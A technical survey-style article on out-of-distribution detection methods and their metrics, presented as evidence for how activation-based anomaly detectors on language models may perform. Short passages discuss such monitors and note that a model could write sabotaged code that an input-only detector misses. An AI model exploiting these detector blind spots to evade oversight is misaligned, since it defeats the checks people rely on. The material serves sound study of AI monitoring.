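# The track record of out-of-distribution detection and what it predicts for language models

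## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether a new input comes from the same source as the data that define normal, usually the data a neural network learned from. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution. Many standard examples come from medicine. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a model that recognises certain skin lesions but, in a clinic, receives pictures of another skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

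An ordinary classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, even a picture that belongs to none of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label an aeroplane as one or the other, often with high confidence. This confidence comes from the last step of the computation, in which a function called the softmax converts the network's raw scores for each class, the logits, into probabilities that sum to one. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so with two classes the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. If a photograph of a dog yields a logit of 5 for dog and 2 for cat, the softmax gives dog about 95%. The aeroplane might yield 1 for dog and −2 for cat, which is far weaker evidence for either animal, but the gap is still 3, so dog still gets about 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified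 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier that misread fewer than 2% of real handwritten digits, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%.

The field grew out of worries about this kind of failure. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed "robustness to distributional change" among the practical safety problems of machine learning. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean audio perform very badly on noisy audio, yet with high confidence. They pointed out that a confident wrong diagnosis never reaches a human for inspection, and that a safety check that itself depends on a trained network can fail silently once the world stops resembling the training data. They wanted systems that often perform well on new data and whose poor performance is detectable, so that the system can act cautiously or ask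 a person. OOD detection took up the second goal, detecting poor performance. Hendrycks and Gimpel published their baseline a few months later. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the task and introducing the still-standard test, which treats one existing dataset as normal and another as the outliers.

### Score, threshold, flag

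Nearly all detectors follow one recipe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, write it as a rule on top of a trained network $f$:

$$G(x; f) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x; f) \ge \lambda \\ \text{normal} & \text{if } S(x; f) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is an anomaly score, a single number that should be higher for stranger inputs, and $\lambda$ is a threshold.

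Most of the field's new ideas have been about how to compute $S$. Some scores use the logits or the softmax probabilities. Others use features, the numbers a network computes internally, usually those from the last layer before the logits. In that layer, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes 2,048 features for each image. Few of them have a clear meaning on their own, but photographs of dogs tend to produce similar lists of features, and a photograph whose list is unlike any from the training data may be out-of-distribution. Many scores of both kinds can be computed from a trained network without retraining it.

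Setting the threshold $\lambda$ requires only normal data, not OOD images. An engineer sets aside, say, 1,000 normal images that the network did not train on, computes their scores, and places $\lambda$ so that 950 fall below it. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of normal inputs. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) objected to the alternative of collecting outliers and training the network to reject them, because there are infinitely many possible outliers and no training set can cover them.

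### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from normal data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the classes or meanings are new. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a vision system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when the same system has to work at night. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts changes of style and domain as covariate shift, along with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool the network.

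The examples are a safer guide than the formal definitions, which are less settled. In the journal version of their paper, Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in the probability of each label given an image, while the distribution of images stays fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the bicycle example, because a new class brings new images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* also notes that a shift in the labels shifts the inputs too.

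In image classification, a detector is normally supposed to flag only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, and a person sorting dogs from cars would not call it unknown. Detectors often flag such harmless differences anyway. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods intended for semantic shift had mostly relied on covariate shift, which works well as long as the test outliers also look different on the surface.

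Outliers are also classed as near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on how different they look from the training data. For a classifier of dog breeds, a new breed would be near-OOD and a house number would be far-OOD. CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and truck. Its usual near-OOD partner is CIFAR-100, which has the same sort of photographs in a hundred other classes. Some of these classes are very similar to those in CIFAR-10. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 contains "automobile" and "truck" while CIFAR-100 contains "pickup truck". The far-OOD partners are images of house numbers, handwritten digits, surface textures and landscapes.

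Researchers define "near" and "far" in different ways. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used "near" for datasets with only semantic shift and "far" for those that also had an obvious change of style. ImageNet has a thousand very diverse classes, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to order the outlier sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped. This problem does not affect the CIFAR results or an early check by Liang and colleagues, who measured the statistical distance between image collections directly and found that detection got worse as the distance shrank.

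Images from different sources can still show the same things. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet before using it as a set of outliers for CIFAR-10, because their contents overlapped with CIFAR. If those images had stayed in, a detector would have scored lower for accepting normal pictures.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector because, if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs falsely flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one.

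For example, suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3.5 and 5. That makes eight pairs of one OOD input and one normal input. The score of 5 is higher than all four normal scores, and 3.5 is higher than three of them. The OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, where an AUROC above 0.9 is excellent and one below 0.6 is a failure.

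The scores in one of their experiments span most of that scale. They trained a program to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tried to detect text from other sources by the program's lower confidence. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not tell an engineer what will happen at the threshold actually in use. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, does. Fix $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Every OOD input is either accepted or caught, so

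$$\text{FPR@95} = P(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) < \lambda) = 1 - P(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) \ge \lambda).$$

In words, FPR@95 is one minus the share of outliers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lower is better.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax-confidence baseline with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers. Its AUROC was 0.953, which is excellent on the rough scale, but its FPR@95 was 34.7%, so it missed more than a third of the outliers when it falsely flagged 5% of the normal images.

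The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a detector of that quality screens 10,000 inputs, ten of which are OOD. It will flag six or seven of those ten, along with about 500 normal inputs, and someone has to review them all. AUROC and FPR@95 don't reflect this problem because neither depends on how rare OOD inputs are.

The meaning of "false positive" in FPR@95 depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers have never agreed on that. Liang and colleagues treated normal inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treated OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of *normal* inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. The OpenOOD benchmark switched conventions between its two versions. The toy scores above show how the choice changes the result, although with so few inputs, "95%"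 has to mean all of them.

| Positive class | Used by | Held fixed | Reported as FPR@95 | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Liang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | 95% of normal inputs accepted | Share of OOD inputs accepted | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| OOD | Hendrycks and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | 95% of OOD inputs caught | Share of normal inputs flagged | 1 of 4, or 25% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, because if the classes are swapped and the scores reversed, correctly ranked pairs stay correctly ranked. FPR@95 can change a lot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated a detector whose FPR@95 was 46% with one class as positive and 80% with the other. Anyone comparing FPR@95 figures across papers therefore has to check how each paper defines it, and some papers do not give a definition.

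The choice also affects what data is needed to set the threshold. If normal inputs are the positive class, the threshold depends only on normal data, so an engineer can set it before deployment. If OOD inputs are the positive class, setting the threshold requires a sample of the outliers the detector is meant to catch, and the result differs for each set of outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise benchmarks for letting the threshold vary in this way, because a deployed detector has to use one threshold for every input it receives.

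### Why the record is a precedent

Detectors for language models now use the same method, with the model's activations in place of a classifier's features. Researchers run a language model on a trusted set, examples on which they are satisfied that it behaves normally, and record its activations. They then fit a description of those activations and flag later cases that depart from it. Mechanistic anomaly detection works this way. Nobody can list the possible problems in advance, and this method doesn't require such a list, an advantage Liang and colleagues also saw for images. A supervised probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of the behaviour sought, needs at least a partial list.

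This shared construction is the reason to treat the older record as evidence. A detector fitted only to normal data has no information about what a real problem looks like, so it uses distance from normal as a stand-in. It misses a problem that leaves the measured numbers inside their usual range, and it raises a false alarm when something harmless pushes them outside. That reasoning isn't specific to photographs, and researchers have been measuring both kinds of error on image classifiers since 2016. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, makes the broader claim that methods for distribution shift and methods for AI safety can be adapted to each other where their definitions match.

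Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2018 that several detectors used only in-distribution data. Results from these detectors are more relevant to language models, because language-model detectors closely resemble them. Other detectors also used outliers. Liang and colleagues tuned their method on 1,000 images held out from each outlier set, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained on a large collection of outliers, though not the ones in the test. Scores obtained that way probably overstate how well a detector would do with no examples of outliers.

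The analogy is also looser because an image detector is used to identify where an input came from, whereas a detector on a language model's activations is often needed to identify how the model arrived at an output, even when the input is ordinary. For example, a model could write sabotaged code in response to a routine programming request, and a detector that examined only the request would miss the sabotage.

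## Scores from the classifier's output: softmax confidence, ODIN and energy

The anomaly scores that need the least compute use only the logits, which every classifier produces anyway. In the formulas below, $f_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ on input $x$, $K$ is the number of classes, and a higher score $S$ still means a more unusual input.

### Maximum softmax probability

The baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel treats low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The score is the highest softmax probability with a minus sign in front:

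$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax confidence can be computed from the logits alone. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.95. The network's average confidence on the scenes was still 72%, so confidence can't be read as the probability that the label is right. The score worked because confidence on CIFAR-10 images was usually even higher.

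Confidence can also be low because a normal image is hard to classify. Softmax confidence predicted which CIFAR-10 test images the network would misclassify, with an AUROC of 0.93. The survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treats detecting such errors and detecting inputs from outside the training distribution as separate tasks, but softmax confidence uses the same score for both.

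Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested softmax confidence on reviews and newsgroup posts. A classifier trained on film reviews was less confident on product reviews, and its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.95. When they trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and used five other newsgroup subjects as outliers, the AUROC was only 0.75.

### ODIN

Liang and colleagues made two changes to the baseline and called the result ODIN, for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks". One change is to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

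$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax. Suppose a network has three classes, dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog might yield logits of 12, 10 and 2, because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like trucks. An unfamiliar picture might yield 6, 3.3 and 3.3. At $T = 1$, the top probability is 0.88 in both cases. At $T = 10$, it is 0.46 for the dog and 0.40 for the unfamiliar picture, so the score can separate them.

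The ordinary softmax misses the difference because it almost ignores classes that are far behind. The truck logit of 2 contributes $e^{-10}$ relative to the dog logit, and the top probability would hardly change if it were −20. A high temperature makes the distant classes count. Liang and colleagues show that when $T$ is large, the top probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \left[f_{\hat y}(x) - f_i(x)\right]}$$

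where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The sum adds up the gaps between the top logit and all the others, so a very high temperature in effect ranks inputs by their average gap. That is 6 for the dog and 2.7 for the unfamiliar picture. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) drops the softmax and scores the average gap directly, after observing that OOD inputs often have flatter logits.

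ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x; T)\right)$$

ODIN uses the gradient $\nabla_x$ to find which way to change each pixel to raise the network's confidence, then moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A common adversarial attack does the reverse, moving pixels to lower confidence in the right answer. Liang and colleagues found that normal images usually have larger gradients than outliers with the same confidence, so the same small change raises their confidence more and widens the gap between the two groups. This adds one backward pass and a second forward pass through the network.

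On CIFAR-10 versus cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN cut the FPR@95 of a DenseNet, a standard image classifier, from 34.7% to 4.3%. The improvement was smaller for a Wide ResNet, another standard design, which went from 38.9% to 23.4% on the same data.

*Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that tuning on images from each outlier set gives a separate $\varepsilon$ for each set, and proposes choosing $\varepsilon$ from normal data alone. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of outliers for tuning made little difference, which would weaken the objection, although an engineer would still need some outliers to tune on.

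ODIN helped much less when the outliers were close to the training data. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers. ODIN reduced FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. With the same network and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the outliers, it reduced FPR@95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

### Maximum logit

A simpler option is to skip the softmax altogether and use the largest logit:

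$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish two very similar breeds of dog, and a clear photograph gives both a logit of 12. The softmax splits the probability between them, so confidence drops to about 50% and the photograph looks anomalous, even though there is strong evidence that it shows a dog and only the breed is uncertain. The largest logit is still 12, so the similarity between the breeds doesn't lower the score.

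On Places365, which has 365 classes of scene, the average AUROC across five sets of outliers was 0.76 with softmax confidence and 0.86 with the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap much less, the two scores had almost equal AUROCs, 0.901 and 0.902.

The gains behind the Places365 average varied widely between test sets. About half the total improvement came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On Places69, a set of scene classes that Places365 does not contain, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64. So the maximum logit fixed a fault in softmax confidence but was still weak at recognising new kinds of scene.

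The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". These networks estimate each label separately, so their probabilities need not sum to one. Applying a softmax to such a network reduced the AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that mostly contain several objects.

### Energy

The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes instead of taking only the largest logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

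$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

and flag inputs whose energy is high. The name and the formula come from statistical physics. They found that temperatures above 1 made the score worse, so $T = 1$ is the usual choice and the method has nothing to tune.

The dog photograph had logits of 12, 10 and 2. A second picture has logits of 4, 2 and −6, each 8 lower. The top probability is 0.88 for both, but the energy is −12.13 for the dog and −4.13 for the second picture. The average gap between the logits is also the same, so a higher temperature doesn't separate the two pictures.

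| Score | Logits (12, 10, 2) | Logits (4, 2, −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Top probability at $T = 10$ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average gap below the top logit | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum logit | 12 | 4 |
| Energy | −12.13 | −4.13 |

Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. With $T = 1$, Liu and colleagues write the connection as

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x).$$

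For the dog this is −12.13 + 12 = −0.13, and for the other picture it is −4.13 + 4 = −0.13. Normal inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, and much of the difference cancels when the softmax combines the two. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network was 100% confident on a CIFAR-10 image and 99% confident on a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

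Negative energy is close to the maximum logit. It is at least as large and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two differ most when several classes have logits close to the maximum. If the cat logit in the dog photograph rose from 10 to 12, softmax confidence would fall to 50%, the maximum logit would stay at 12, and the energy would drop slightly, to −12.69. An ambiguous picture therefore gets a slightly more normal energy score than a clear one with the same top logit.

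The main experiment tested a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 against six sets of outliers. The average FPR@95 fell from 51.0% with softmax confidence to 33.0% with energy, while the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. ODIN scored 35.7% and 0.911, so energy did about as well without any tuning. On CIFAR-100, energy reduced the FPR@95 by less, from 80.4% to 73.6%, and still missed almost three quarters of the outliers.

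### Does energy track how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning that inputs with higher energy are rarer in the training distribution. If this were true, it would justify the score much better than a good result on six image datasets does.

The claim starts from a formula that turns energy into a density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

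Here $Z$ is the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs, which makes the density sum to one. Low energy then means high density by definition. Almost any score can be converted into a density this way, but the result may not resemble the density of the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that this one should, because training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of training images.

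Training probably does have this tendency, but it doesn't guarantee the result, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 100 to every logit for an image would leave its probabilities and loss unchanged but lower its energy by 100. Two networks could therefore assign the same probabilities to every image, and so have the same loss, but rank the images in completely different orders by energy.

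Results in the same paper give some further reason to doubt that energy works by estimating density. House numbers and surface textures are both very unlike CIFAR-10, so a good density estimate should separate them from it easily. Energy had a slightly lower AUROC than softmax confidence on both, 0.910 against 0.919 for house numbers and 0.852 against 0.885 for textures, although its FPR@95 was better. The paper also lists results for JEM, a model trained to fit the density of the images. JEM's density estimate got an AUROC of 0.67 on house numbers, far below the 0.91 that energy got from an ordinary classifier. A poor fit could explain JEM's result, but the gap still makes it hard to credit energy's success to density.

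A more modest explanation is that a network learns features that are evidence for its own classes, and an unfamiliar picture often contains fewer of these features, so all the logits are lower. Energy would then be useful because of a tendency in trained classifiers that could weaken with a different network or a different kind of outlier.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier to control the level of its logits directly, penalizing normal images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. This cut the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%, but it required a huge collection of outlier images scraped from the web.

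### Why confidence can grow without limit

A deeper problem with softmax confidence is that it can be high even for inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$. Most of the image classifiers in this literature use ReLUs.

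The argument begins with the shape of the function that such a network computes. Each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is just a linear function plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ is a list of weights, one for each pixel, $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum of the pixels, and $a_k$ is a constant. When a unit switches, the weights and constants change. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides and is linear within each one. Such a function is called piecewise linear, or more exactly piecewise affine.

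Multiplying any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ gives points $\alpha x$ along a ray that leads away from the training data. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

Inside that last region, the logits along the ray are

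$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k.$$

Each logit is now a linear function of $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Unless classes tie for the largest slope, the lead of the class with the largest slope grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1. For two classes with slopes 0.3 and 0.2 and zero constants, the leading class gets 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and more than 99.99% at $\alpha = 100$.

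The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in the same region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the problem, because dividing the logits by 1,000 only means that $\alpha$ has to be about 1,000 times larger to reach the same confidence. ODIN's perturbation doesn't prevent it either, since it moves the input towards higher confidence.

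The theorem proves less for images, because pixel values have a maximum and a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tested how much it matters. They generated images of random noise and multiplied each one until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the multiplied images were invalid, so the researchers cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. Ordinary networks still gave over 95% confidence to more than 98% of the resulting images.

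The theorem is about softmax confidence, but the maximum logit and energy also have a problem on these lines. If the steepest logit slope along a line is positive, the top logit rises and the energy falls without limit, so both scores rate an input as *more* normal the further it is from the data. This also counts against the density claim, because a real density has to shrink towards zero far from the data.

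Hein and colleagues reduced the problem but could not remove it. They trained networks on noise images as well as real ones, with a penalty for confidence on the noise. During training, they also searched near each noise image for variants that produced high confidence, and penalised those too. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting noise rose from 0.827 to 1.000, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the training data, did not improve (0.856 before, 0.852 after).

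Unlike ordinary classifiers such as ReLU networks, radial basis function networks measure how far an input is from the training examples. In this older design, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink as that distance grows. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, and confidence is low because the softmax gives every class about the same probability.

### Clipping and rescaling the features

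Later methods keep the energy score but change the features before the network computes its logits. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found that the last layer of features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had similar averages and varied by similar amounts on normal images. A few features were often far larger than the rest on OOD images.

These spikes can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a feature normally stays below 1 and has a weight of 0.5 for "dog". If an unfamiliar image raises the feature to 10, the feature adds 5 to the dog logit and the energy falls. The large value is abnormal, but in a score computed from the logits it counts as evidence for a known class.

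ReAct limits every feature $h_i$ to a maximum value $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \min(h_i(x), c)$$

The network then computes its logits from the limited features, and the detector computes the energy as before. In the example, with $c = 1$, the spike would add only 0.5. Sun and colleagues set $c$ so that 90% of feature values on normal images fall below it. They chose this percentage using images of random noise, so they did not tune the method on the test outliers.

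ReAct cut the average FPR@95 of energy from 58.4% to 31.4% with ImageNet as the normal data and four outlier sets (one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures). It helped most on plants and animals, where the rate fell from 55.7% to 20.4%, and least on textures, where it fell from 53.7% to 47.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. Clipping also lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet from 75.1% to 73.8%, but using the original features to classify the images the detector accepts avoids this loss.

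Setting the limit too low can make detection worse than with no clipping. When Sun and colleagues set it so that only 65% of normal values fell below it, FPR@95 rose to 74.6%, because clipping then removed information from normal images too.

ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large share of each input's features, lightly adjusts the rest, and then computes the energy. SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), keeps all of an input's features and multiplies them by a single factor computed from those features.

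SCALE works only if the factor differs between images. Multiplying every image's features by 2 would roughly double all the logits and leave the images in almost the same order. A factor that is usually larger for normal images than for outliers pushes their energies apart. Because all the features of one image are multiplied by the same factor, the order of the classes doesn't change, apart from a small effect of the constants in the last layer. SCALE therefore avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with clipping or removing features. On ImageNet, it improved on the best version of ASH by 1.73 points of AUROC for near-OOD images and 0.26 for far-OOD images.

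All three methods depend on regularities that researchers noticed in particular trained networks. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) reports that many detectors perform worse on a different architecture, and proposes scaling the logits as a more portable alternative. ReAct also worked on MobileNet, a smaller network for phones, but the improvement was smaller, from 62.4% to 45.0%.

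### Deep ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks and see whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simple way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The networks in an ensemble usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities:

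$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

where $M$ is the number of networks and $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$.

Researchers expected disagreement between networks to reveal unfamiliar inputs because training makes the networks agree only on inputs like the training data. Networks trained to tell dogs from cats all learn to label the training photographs of dogs as dogs. Their training doesn't determine how they label a photograph of an aeroplane, so different random starting weights could lead one network to answer "dog" and another "cat".

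A common measure of disagreement between networks is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If two networks both give 50% to dog and 50% to cat, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 95% to dog and the other gives 95% to cat, the average is still 50–50, but each network's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is 0.71 bits. A single network's softmax confidence can't capture this difference.

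Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble could even help with the ReLU problem. According to the theorem, each network becomes confident in *some* class far from the data. That class might differ between networks, and their averaged prediction would then be uncertain.

But the networks in an ensemble may agree on an OOD input, because they learned from the same images and may have picked up the same shortcuts. If they all recognise dogs mainly by fur, they may all call a wolf or a fur coat a dog. Hein and colleagues, citing work on disease detection, wrote that ensembles could not be used for OOD detection, but they did not test any. An ensemble of $M$ networks also takes $M$ times as much computation to train and run as a single network, while computing the energy score adds almost none.

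## Distances between features: Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours

Computing the logits discards part of the information in the features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 directions without changing any logit. A detector that uses the features themselves can detect changes in those directions. It records their values for the training images and gives a new image a high anomaly score if its features are far from those of the training images. Some detectors for language models measure the same distances between activations.

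### The Mahalanobis distance

The best-known score of this kind comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They start by running the training images through a trained classifier and averaging the features $h(x)$ within each class:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h(x_i)$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of training images in class $k$, and $y_i$ is the label of image $i$. They then compute one covariance matrix for all classes together, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary with each other:

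$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} (h(x_i) - \mu_k)(h(x_i) - \mu_k)^\top$$

The anomaly score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k \, (h(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_k)$$

Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal data vary little. Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, with cats centred on (−5, 0) and dogs on (5, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the covariance matrix is diag(4, 0.25). An image at (8, 0) is 3 units, or 1.5 standard deviations, from the dog mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.25. An image at (5, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away, but this is 3 standard deviations, so its squared Mahalanobis distance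 is 9.

Classes share a covariance matrix partly because most datasets have too few images to estimate one for each class. ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, and a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 images has no inverse. Sharing a matrix requires assuming that the features of every class spread out in the same way.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link between the softmax and the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean and the shared covariance, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of images in class $k$. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class $k$ is then the following, plus a constant that is the same for every class:

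$$-\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2} \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k + \log \pi_k$$

The first term doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of the features, like a logit. The distance still includes the cancelled term, which grows with the square of the features as they move away from the data, so it can flag an image on which the softmax is confident.

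This argument shows that a softmax classifier could have Gaussian features, but many other arrangements would give the same probabilities. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This is good evidence that the classes form separate clusters, but not that the clusters are Gaussian. If the clusters are Gaussian, the fit is also a density model of the features, known as a Gaussian mixture.

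### What Lee and colleagues tuned

The full method has two further parts. The first changes the image slightly, as ODIN does, but to reduce the distance to the nearest class instead of raising the softmax confidence. The second computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes their weighted sum. The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the outliers. Throughout this section, FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted.

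| Score | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer of features | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| The same, with the image changed | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| The same, with several layers but no image change | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Both additions | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The distance alone was clearly better than softmax confidence but worse than ODIN, and the two additions accounted for most of the final result. The class means and covariance came from normal data only, but Lee and colleagues chose the size of the image change and the layer weights using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same outlier set as the test. They found the weights by training a logistic regression to separate the two groups, so the full detector is partly a supervised classifier.

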